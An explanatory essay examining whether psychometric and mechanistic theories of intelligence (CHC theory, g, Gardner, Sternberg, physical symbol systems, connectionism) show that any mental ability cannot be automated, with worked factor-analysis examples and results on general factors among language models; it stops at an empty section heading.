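# Do theories of intelligence show that some mental abilities cannot be automated?

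## The claim, and what a theory would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with at least human-level general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well across the range of mental tasks that people can do or learn to do. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build such a machine, and some think nobody ever will. One group of sceptics argues that general intelligence includes some ability, such as judgement, insight or the capacity to cope with new situations, that no machine can have. A common reply is that no accepted theory of intelligence implies this, so people should expect AI to keep improving as it has so far. Both sides often state their case loosely, so a large part of judging the dispute is working out what each side claims.

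A component ability is one that, according to some theory, is part of general intelligence or necessary for it. Examples include fluid reasoning (working out unfamiliar problems) and storing things in long-term memory. Automating an ability means building a machine that performs as well as people on the tasks that require it, regardless of how the machine works. A barrier claim is the claim that nobody can automate a particular component ability.

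The sceptic's argument then runs:

1. General intelligence requires component ability X.
2. Nobody can automate X.
3. So nobody can build AGI.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. Most of the dispute is about step 2, the barrier claim. In 1950, Alan Turing described critics who grant that machines can do a great deal but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X" (quoted in the online summary *Can computers think*). Sceptics have since filled in the X in many ways. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, name dialogue and open-ended adaptation to novel situations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) mentions three candidates for a single missing ingredient: symbol grounding (the tie between words and the things they stand for), causal reasoning and embodiment. It proposes instead that general intelligence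 depends on several properties at once, none of them reducible to the others. That makes step 1 longer, but step 2 still requires at least one property on the list that nobody can automate.

The reply has steps of its own:

1. No accepted theory of intelligence entails step 2 of the sceptic's argument, whatever X is.
2. Machines have kept improving at tasks that call for intelligence.
3. With no theory to cancel the support that this record gives, people should expect progress to continue.

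This is the argument from absence. It does not show that the barrier claim is false, and how strongly the missing theory counts as evidence is a separate question. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) cite the record of progress when they discuss whether scientific barriers will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. They point out that the accuracy of language models has risen predictably with the computing power devoted to them, that models trained with more computing power also tend to develop new capabilities, and that talent and money are flowing into the field. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a barrier.

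### Five senses of "cannot"

The word "cannot" hides inside step 2, and it has at least five senses, which differ a lot in strength.

The strongest form of the claim is that automating an ability would contradict logic or mathematics, so no future invention could do it. J. R. Lucas made an argument of this type in 1961. He held that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for every machine there is some truth that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes him to reject the argument.

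A barrier could also come from physics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has long held that human understanding depends on a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate. His opponents can appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this principle is an unproven conjecture about physics.

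A task is intractable if a machine could solve it in principle, but the time or resources needed grow beyond any practical limit as the problem gets bigger. In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that achieving AGI through learning is intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof has a specific flaw.

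Much of today's scepticism is about current methods. Cappelen and colleagues report the view, which they associate with Gary Marcus, that planning cannot come from making language models larger and that AGI will need a new architecture. The subtitle of *The AI Race* calls current neural-network architectures "a Poor Basis for AGI", and Live Science headlined its report on a survey of researchers *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. All of these claims could be true even if some other method would work. Cappelen and colleagues think that limits on scaling may be more informative about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years. Claims about methods can also become outdated quickly. Some respondents to the survey saw it as a sign of trouble that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released a model of that name in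 August 2025.

The weakest sense is that automating X would cost too much. In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson expected computing power to grow by at least a few more orders of magnitude before energy costs became prohibitive. He thought better algorithms would then likely substitute for further orders of magnitude. Barriers of this type usually have this problem, because costs can change. Arguments from cost are sometimes hard to distinguish from arguments from physics. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, sets out to argue from "the physical reality of computation", a phrase that could describe either. A prohibitive energy cost is a physical fact, as is a law of nature that forbids a computation, but engineers can only change the cost.

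If automating a mental ability is mathematically impossible, then no method or budget will achieve it. But showing that one method can't automate the ability, or that this decade's budgets are too small to do it, doesn't show that no machine could.

Landgrebe and Smith, for example, conclude that AGI is "mathematically impossible" and that no machine will ever achieve it. They reason that computers execute algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its environment. But when they answer the objection from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, they say that they do not take the behaviour of such a system to be uncomputable once known. They argue instead that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions, which for a brain would mean describing the quantum state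 of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They accept that simulation in principle is compatible with what they call the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models.

So the meaning of "cannot" has changed. If its premises hold, the argument supports the claim that people have no way to obtain a certain kind of model. To get from there to "no machine will ever", Landgrebe and Smith need two further premises: that people will never find the mathematics, and that a machine needs a model of the whole system to perform as well as people do. They accept both. For the first, they offer mainly their judgement that the human mind is not capable of creating such mathematics, which is a forecast about mathematicians, not a theorem. They make a similar leap when they discuss machine learning. They argue that low error on training data gives "no guarantee" of good performance once the situations a system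 meets differ from those it trained on (a difference called distribution shift). That is correct, but a system may still do well without a guarantee, and people have no such guarantee either.

### Performance and inner states

The claim that some mental abilities cannot be automated can be about what a machine does or about what goes on inside it. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing answered in 1950, made the second kind of claim. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, but conceded that one could artificially signal such feelings, calling this "an easy contrivance".

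Aaronson calls it "logically distinct" to ask whether AI will surpass people at every task and whether it will ever truly think. Someone could consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other. When a commenter told him that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he answered that it would then only seem to change civilization. Aaronson also doesn't know how anyone would test one ability that, as he describes it, Penrose asks of the machine, which is to "just see" that the axioms of set theory are consistent. A machine can always report that it sees this. *The AI Race* lists consciousness as an optional requirement for AGI because it is unclear how to assess a program for it or whether intelligence needs it.

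The question is about performance, because the disputed forecasts are about what machines will be able to do. Consciousness may matter a great deal for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat a machine, but it is relevant here only if some task that people can do is impossible without it.

Mixing the two questions produces a common mistake, for example when X is "understanding". If the word refers to a performance, such as explaining a text or applying an idea to a new case, step 1 of the sceptic's argument holds because people do these things, but step 2 needs evidence about what machines can do. If the word refers to an inner state, step 2 may well be true, but step 1 is in doubt because a machine might do every task well without having that state. An argument that uses the first meaning in step 1 and the second in step 2 proves nothing about AGI.

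### What a theory can do to a barrier claim

A theory of intelligence can support a barrier claim, contradict it, or have no implications for it either way.

To support the claim, a theory must identify something the performance requires and explain why no machine can have it. To contradict the claim, a theory must identify something sufficient for the performance and explain why a machine can have it. A theory that only sorts abilities into kinds can do neither, however well it sorts them, because it has no account of what produces the performance and no premise about machines.

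The requirement also has to hold for anything that performs the task, but many findings about the mind are about people. Strong chess players may rely on patterns they have picked up over years of play, but that doesn't mean a machine must do the same. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves.

The claim must also state the performance precisely enough to reason about. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), between a system A, a family of tasks 𝒯, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a standard of performance Π, and a limit on resources B. On this view, a claim that leaves these out is undefined, and so neither true nor false. The paper directs this argument at claims that AGI exists or is inevitable, but it also applies to claims that AGI is impossible. "No machine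 can show judgement" needs specified tasks, a standard and a resource limit before any theory can bear on it.

The best-known statement of the opposite view had no theory behind it either. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the funding proposal that gave the field its name. They started from the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and any other feature of intelligence, could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They acknowledged that nobody had very precisely formulated the idea that much of human thought consists in manipulating words by rules, or worked out examples of it. They called their idea about creativity, that it adds some randomness to otherwise orderly thinking, "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete". The roboticist Brooks,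 in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, notes that the proposal contains no description of human intelligence and no argument that machines can have it.

However, the conjecture and the barrier claim are not exact opposites, because both could be false. McCarthy and colleagues expected people to describe a feature of intelligence first and then program it. Landgrebe and Smith also assume that the description comes first, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they think people will never produce one. But builders may not need the description. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that modern AI has advanced largely by trying things and keeping what performs well, without the scientific understanding that usually comes before reliable technology. If that can continue, machines could match people at tasks that require some feature of intelligence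 even if no one can ever describe that feature precisely, which would make the Dartmouth conjecture false.

### Claims that name no component

A barrier claim has to name a component before any of this applies, and many don't. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) examine a family of such claims, which they call "Justaism", a term they take from Aaronson. These claims hold that large language models (LLMs) are "just" next-token predictors (a token is a word or a piece of one), function approximators or stochastic parrots, and therefore lack some capacity that real thought requires. Hussain and colleagues complain that the people who make these claims often don't say which capacity they mean.

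Hussain and colleagues separate two forms of the argument. The first is that because a model learned by the simple task of predicting the next token, it cannot be doing anything as substantial as thinking. They answer that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors only for reproduction. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since the ancestral environment may have been richer than online text and may have favoured goals more conducive to cognition. Still, people with goals of their own wrote most of the training text, and a model that captures those goals will predict the text better. Several well-known theories of the human mind also give a central place to something as simple as prediction. And most current models are trained further with human feedback or rule-based rewards, so it is now often false that they were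 "only trained to predict the next token".

The other form is "it's just a machine". The strongest version defines cognition as human, so what the model lacks is humanness. Hussain and colleagues grant that this is logically valid but object that it is unproductive, since researchers on animal minds learned a lot by extending concepts once reserved for people. A more direct objection to it as a barrier claim is that if X is humanness, no task requires it, so nothing follows about what machines will be able to do. A milder version asks only for a high standard of evidence, because people so readily see thought in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues accept this concern but also point to the opposite tendency, to regard human thought as too special for anything else to share. They recommend modesty about human cognition, the same standards when comparing people and models, and tests of observable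 behaviour.

Their argument establishes that the word "just" cannot take the place of a premise, but it has limits, most of which they state themselves. It concerns cognition in general, a broader topic than performance. They do not argue that language models think. The argument also does not apply to critics who do supply a premise, including John Searle, as well as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who distinguish the form of language from its meaning.

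A theory must also define the component it names precisely enough that claims about it can be refuted. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point out that psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, and they warn that poorly specified concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. They are criticizing how AI researchers talk about AGI, but the claim "Machines lack true insight" has the same defect if its defender can decide, each time a machine succeeds at a task, that the task never needed true insight.

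### The questions to ask

Someone judging a barrier claim can ask these questions in order, and can often stop if the claim fails an early one.

1. Which component ability does the claim name, and which tasks call for it?
2. Is the claim about performance on those tasks or about an inner state? If it is about an inner state, which task is impossible without that state?
3. Does general intelligence require the ability, or is it only the way people happen to do things?
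4. In which sense can nobody automate it: logic or mathematics, physics, intractability, the limits of one method, or cost? Does the argument establish that same sense?
5. Which theory or proof supports the claim, how well do researchers accept it, and does it contain a premise about machines?
6. Have machines already matched people on the tasks in question?
7. If no theory settles the matter and no machine has yet done the tasks, what should anyone expect, and how confidently?

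## What theories of human abilities say about the components

Most component abilities that have names got them from psychologists who gave many people many different tests and looked at which scores were correlated. A psychometric theory is an account, based on these correlations, of which abilities people differ in.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single underlying quantity, g (for general intelligence), accounts for it. The pattern itself has held up well. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and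 1 a perfect one.

In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone thought that a single number was not enough to describe a person's intelligence. He proposed seven primary abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualization, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the leading theory of this type today, combines the two ideas. It has g at the top, a set of broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in the current version and describe the seven that researchers study most: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (understanding and communicating what a culture considers worth knowing), short-term memory, visual processing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed, and reading and writing. The narrow abilities are more specific, such as quantitative reasoning, which comes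 under fluid reasoning. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades.

CHC theory helps identify which component a barrier claim names and which tasks require it, which is the first question to ask about such a claim. The theory's abilities have definitions and tests, which "insight" and "judgement" usually lack. Whether the theory helps with any of the later questions depends on how psychologists arrive at its list of abilities.

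### How factor analysis works

Spearman, Thurstone and the founders of CHC theory all relied on factor analysis. The method starts from a table of correlations and looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce it. In the simplest version there is one factor, and a person's score on test j, in standard deviations from the average, is

zⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here g is the person's standing on the factor, also in standard deviations. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the score depends on the factor. The last term, eⱼ, is everything else that affects the score on that one test, such as a specialized skill or luck on the day. The model assumes that these leftover parts are unrelated to g and to each other. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

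rⱼₖ = λⱼλₖ

Take four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The six correlations are:

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Puzzles (0.6) | Recall (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the test's variance (its spread of scores) that the factor explains. The squares here are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. They add up to 1.74, and their average across the four tests is 0.435, so the factor explains 43.5% of the variance. This is within the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give as typical for people.

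Researchers have to work out the loadings from the correlations. For the vocabulary test, they can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of the test's loading of 0.8. Using arithmetic and recall instead gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. If different pairs of tests gave clearly different answers, one factor would not be enough, so data can refute the one-factor model.

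With two or more factors, the correlations between test scores don't determine a single set of factors. Researchers can rotate one set into another that predicts exactly the same correlations, just as a hiker can describe the same position by distances north and east or by distances northeast and southeast. This is partly why Spearman and Thurstone could list different components without disagreeing much about the scores. (Thurstone later allowed his primary abilities to correlate, which left room for a general factor above them.) The number of components has varied a lot in later theories, with J. P. Guilford proposing as many as 150. So the number in a psychometric theory depends partly on which tests researchers chose and how they rotated the factors.

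### Why the list of factors settles nothing about machines

The calculation above depends only on differences between people. If every person scored ten points higher on the vocabulary test, the correlations, loadings and share of variance explained would stay the same.

Now suppose that all four tests require people to keep in mind what the task is, and that everyone can do this equally well. Nobody could score anything without this ability. But it adds the same amount to everyone's score, so it doesn't affect the correlations, and factor analysis finds no factor for it. A list of factors can therefore leave out abilities that nearly all people share, such as common sense or coping with an ordinary surprise, and these are often the ones that sceptics say machines lack.

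The list can also contain abilities that general intelligence doesn't require. People differ reliably in processing speed, but a slow thinker with enough time may do most tasks as well as a fast one. So we can't establish step 1 of the sceptic's argument for an ability just by showing that CHC theory includes it.

CHC theory neither supports nor undermines step 2, because it only classifies abilities. Its definition of fluid reasoning, for example, includes nothing that only a person could have. A test designer can use a loading of 0.8 to choose a good measure of g, but the loading contains no information that an engineer could use to build a system.

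People who make predictions about machines in CHC terms have to base them on something other than CHC theory. Ilić and Gignac wrote that language models should not be expected to solve visual problems, because the models they were discussing had learned only from text. That is a fact about those models, and it would be true even if CHC theory were false. Newer models have learned from more than text. In the CHC-based scores that Fourati reprints, visual processing rises from 0 out of 100 for GPT-4 to 40 for GPT-5.

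### Three explanations of the general factor

A sceptic or an optimist might still hope to learn more from g by finding out what produces it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a cause, which many researchers reject.

One explanation is a common cause. Spearman thought of g as mental energy, the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or the efficiency of neurons, and others have proposed a network that connects the brain's frontal and parietal regions.

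Another is overlap, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Suppose that the mind consists of very many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random share of them. If one test uses 64% of the elements and another uses 49%, then about 31% (0.64 × 0.49) serve both, and the correlation between the tests is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. With shares of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% for the four tests, all six correlations exactly match the table. Factor analysis would yield a general factor explaining 43.5% of the variance, even though this mind consists only of small, independent elements. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a similar modern theory, in which many different tests use the same processes for controlling attention.

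Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. According to this theory, abilities start out more or less unrelated in childhood, and then improving one helps improve the others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about problems stated in words, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. These effects would make the scores correlate by adulthood without a common cause.

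The evidence that people usually cite for g fits more than one explanation. Krakauer mentions a finding that the general factors from different test batteries correlate above 0.95. A common cause would explain this, but so would Thomson's elements, since two broad batteries would each draw on most of those elements.

Deriving a barrier to automation from any of the three explanations would take a theory of how thinking works, which is a different kind of theory from CHC. If the common cause is processing speed, machines don't obviously lack it. If it is the efficiency of neurons, machines have none, but someone would still have to show that the tasks require them. Under the overlap explanation, machines would fail a whole range of tests at once if one widely shared element were impossible to automate and machines had to use the same elements as people. But Thomson's theory doesn't identify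 any of the elements, and a machine may do the same tasks with different ones. Mutualism would suggest that a system unable to acquire one ability would fall behind in others, but the theory is about growing children, and the size of the effect in a machine is unknown.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the single scale of intelligence. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, the naturalist's ability to tell plants, animals or cloud formations apart. He did not use factor analysis, but required each candidate to meet eight criteria. These include that the ability has a basis in the brain, can be isolated by brain damage, develops along its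 own path from novice to expert, and is visible across cultures (Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura, *Who Owns Intelligence?*, 2024).

The best evidence for Gardner's theory comes from neurology. Damage to one part of the brain can destroy a person's ability to use one kind of symbol and spare the others, and Gardner studied such patients himself. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, he dismisses the complaint that his theory lacks empirical support as "nonsense" and says that the book draws on hundreds of studies. But he also says that it is "not an experimental theory" and that no experiment could prove it right or wrong. He compares it to geology and evolutionary biology, which are also not experimental in the usual sense. The comparison is limited, since geologists make claims that a new fossil or rock sample could refute.

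Gardner says he might combine musical and spatial abilities if they were highly correlated. By this standard, the positive manifold is a problem for his theory. He claims that strength in one of the linguistic, logical and spatial faculties does not predict strength in the other two, but Ilić and Gignac report that people with higher verbal skills tend to have higher spatial skills, better memories and faster processing. The brain-damage evidence doesn't resolve this in his favour, because abilities that can be damaged separately can still be correlated. A person's heart and lungs can fail separately, yet people with strong hearts tend to have good lungs. Overall, the evidence fits the partly separate abilities of CHC theory better than it fits independent ones.

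Gardner has written a good deal about AI since 2024, and he agrees with the sceptics less than readers of *Frames of Mind* might expect. Gardner (2025), in *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, revisits the five kinds of mind he recommended cultivating two decades earlier. He thinks AI now appears superior to people in the first three, which are mastering a discipline, synthesizing large amounts of information, and creating. He wants people to keep the other two, the respectful and the ethical mind. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (2026), he writes that people's social, ethical and moral lives "cannot and should not be consigned to any artificial entity".

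The theory of multiple intelligences doesn't imply that any mental ability can or cannot be automated. In *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*, an interview first published in August 2026, Hess asked Gardner how the theory informs his thinking about AI. Gardner said that when he first presented it, "it never occurred to me to consider the relation between human and computational cognition". His interest in AI began when a colleague showed him how well it could help with synthesis, and his research team then used it to code long interviews in moments instead of hours. These experiences are evidence about what machines do, but synthesizing isn't one of his eight intelligences, and he says the theory was of little use when he tried to describe his own talent for it.

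Gardner's verdict on ethics is about who should be responsible, although the word "cannot" makes it sound like a barrier claim. His reason is that people are the guardians of the planet and must not give up that role, which would apply even if machines performed perfectly. He grants that a language model's advice on an ethical dilemma may be wiser than most people's, and he expects designers to build systems that treat people with respect. The verdict is also outside his theory by his own account. On his website he calls his description of the intelligences "strictly amoral", since people can use any of them well or badly, and in the 2026 interview about the theory he treats emotions and ethics as separate domains.

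Keinanen (2025), in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence*, a post on a website about Gardner's theory, comes closer to identifying a barrier to automation. Keinanen asks whether the other intelligences could exist without kinesthetic intelligence and the human body. If they couldn't, a machine without such a body would lack all of them. But this premise isn't part of Gardner's theory. Keinanen presents it as a "tweak" to Gardner's formulation, though it is a large one, because Gardner treats the intelligences as relatively independent.

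### Sternberg's three kinds of intelligence

Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory divides intelligence into analytic, creative and practical forms. He argues that conventional tests measure mainly the analytic form and miss much of what people need in life. Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, argued in a 2003 review that Sternberg had not shown practical intelligence to be separate from g. In 2006 Sternberg and his collaborators reported that adding tests of creative and practical skills to SAT scores improved predictions of American students' first-year college grades. That result doesn't settle the dispute, since extra tests can improve a forecast by measuring g more thoroughly or by picking up motivation.

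Sternberg's theory separates creative and practical abilities from analytic ability in people. It doesn't follow that a machine with strong analytic ability must be weak in the other two, or that anything prevents engineers from automating all three. The theory might seem more promising to a sceptic than CHC theory because creativity and practical sense are popular choices for the ability that no machine can have.

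Ilić and Gignac cite a 2011 paper by Sternberg, among other works, for the claim that true intelligence includes self-awareness and the ability to improve by evaluating oneself. Part of this claim comes from Sternberg's theory, which counts planning and checking one's own work among the basic processes of intelligence. Self-awareness is harder to find in the theory if it means consciousness, an inner state. The theory doesn't imply that a machine couldn't plan or check its own work.

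### General factors among language models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI systems) as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They selected the models from 3,862 on the Hugging Face website by removing near-duplicates. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

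Later studies have had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found a dominant first component in a much smaller sample. He gathered scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
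|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 77% |

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) finds the same pattern in a Danish-language benchmark, where one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to the first factor, but finds up to three components larger than chance would produce, so one number may not capture everything.

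These percentages are not all comparable, because Krakauer used principal component analysis, which gives higher figures than factor analysis. It doesn't separate the part of a score that the tests share from the rest. On the four human tests above, the first principal component would account for about 57% of the variance, compared with 43.5% for the general factor. The general factor still looks stronger among models than among people, since Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis and got 65.6%. They suggest it is stronger because their tests were unusually reliable, as a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and because the tests were more alike than those in a full human battery, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

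The general factor among models doesn't arise only because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over release dates from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. The factor could also come from other differences between models, such as size, the amount of training data or the skill of the team. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), with smaller gains among the larger models.

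Krakauer also thinks that the general factor is weakening as companies specialize. Its share fell from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months, but these groups are too small to put much weight on. Once the first component is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models trade one skill for another. But the negative average isn't evidence of trade-offs, because removing a component on which five benchmarks load almost equally forces what is left to sum to roughly zero, and that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Individual pairs of benchmarks may still be informative.

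If the general factor among models is real, it mainly means that a model that does well on one of these benchmarks will probably do well on the others, so a single score is a fair summary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also treats the result as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

It doesn't follow that the models work the way people do. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests under four of CHC theory's broad abilities and expected to find four matching factors below the general one. The four-factor model failed, and they found only one such factor, which combined knowledge with reading. They say their tests of fluid reasoning were poor, so this is weak evidence against a human-like structure. Researchers established the links between g and outcomes such as job performance by studying people, so those links can't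 be assumed to hold for models.

A general factor means that scores on different tests rise and fall together, whatever their level. Finding one in AI models therefore does not show that they have general intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI. Krakauer writes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", which concern only this correlation. The 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample solved on average 18% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, yet their scores showed a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" for what they found, and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

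The most serious limit for barrier claims is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the people or models tested differ. An ability that every person has equally produces no factor, and neither does one that every model lacks. If all 591 models had scored zero on a test of storing new things in long-term memory, that test would have had no variance and no correlation with any other test, and the general factor among the other tests would have been just as strong. A sceptic can therefore accept every number in the table and still say that machines are missing a component.

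## What theories of how thinking works say about the components

A sceptic who accepts every result from factor analysis still has to explain why machines would fail at particular tasks. That requires a mechanistic theory, a theory of how a mind or brain produces intelligent behaviour. Some of the best-known mechanistic theories imply that machines can have every component ability, while others seem to support the claim that some abilities cannot be automated.

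### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon (1975) present the most optimistic theory in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions, and that has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which the system can carry out, as a computer does with a line of a program.

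Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. General intelligent action means behaviour of human scope that suits the system's goals and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

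If the sufficiency claim is true, neither logic nor physics rules out automating any ability that general intelligence requires. The system could still be too expensive to build, since the claim doesn't specify how large it must be. The necessity claim implies that machines that are not symbol systems cannot have general intelligence.

Newell and Simon call the hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem", so they do not claim to have proved it. Part of their evidence was two decades of programs for tasks such as solving puzzles, interpreting visual scenes and playing chess. Chess programs had gone from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. They also cited programs that modelled how people solve problems, based partly on recordings of people thinking aloud. Finally, they counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence, because no one had shown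 that the mechanisms in either of psychology's main alternatives were enough for complex tasks.

In the same lecture they proposed that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating possible solutions and trying the promising ones first. Without good guidance, there are soon too many possibilities to search. If each chess position allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences.

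Whether today's language models support the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. If a symbol must stand for something, the models look like evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, because they work by multiplying long lists of numbers, most of which don't stand for anything people can identify. If every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory counts, the models are symbol systems, but so is every other computer program. The online article *Physical symbol system* quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who write that on this broad reading the sufficiency of symbol systems for intelligence is "a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic. But a sceptic like Penrose, who thinks understanding depends on physics no computer can simulate, would not accept even the broad version. So the hypothesis contradicts claims that some abilities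 can't be automated, but it can't refute them without independent evidence that it is true.

### Connectionism

The main rival to the symbolic approach is connectionism, the view that thinking arises from many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that work in parallel. Knowledge is spread across the strengths of the connections between these units. Lake, Ullman and colleagues write in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that connectionists usually train a fairly generic network on a task and add special structure only if they must. In the 1980s, connectionists trained networks that formed the English past tense as if following a rule, although nobody had programmed one.

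Connectionism doesn't identify any component of thinking as impossible to automate. Connectionists are optimistic about automation because they assume that a general learning method can produce every ability, given enough examples and a big enough network.

An early objection was a mathematical result about a simple network called a perceptron. A perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, outputs 1 when

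w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where w₁ and w₂ are connection strengths and t is a threshold. No perceptron of this kind can detect whether exactly one input is on. It would have to output 0 when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It would have to output 1 when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

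In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this type. According to *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017), Minsky and Papert's book gave the symbolic approach an advantage for a while, until later discoveries about neural networks overcame the limits. A network can solve the two-input problem with a middle layer in which one unit detects whether at least one input is on and another detects whether both are. The theorem still holds for networks without that layer.

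Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they argued that nothing in a connectionist network guarantees this ability. But a network can have an ability that its design doesn't guarantee. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a standard network, trained on many small artificial languages, combined new words about as systematically as people did.

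Today's language models are connectionist systems, so their successes are evidence for connectionism, but those successes don't show that general learning will produce every component. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues on models trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The models improved a lot on the kinds of tasks they had trained on, but the gains often vanished on other kinds of tasks.

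### Ingredients of human learning

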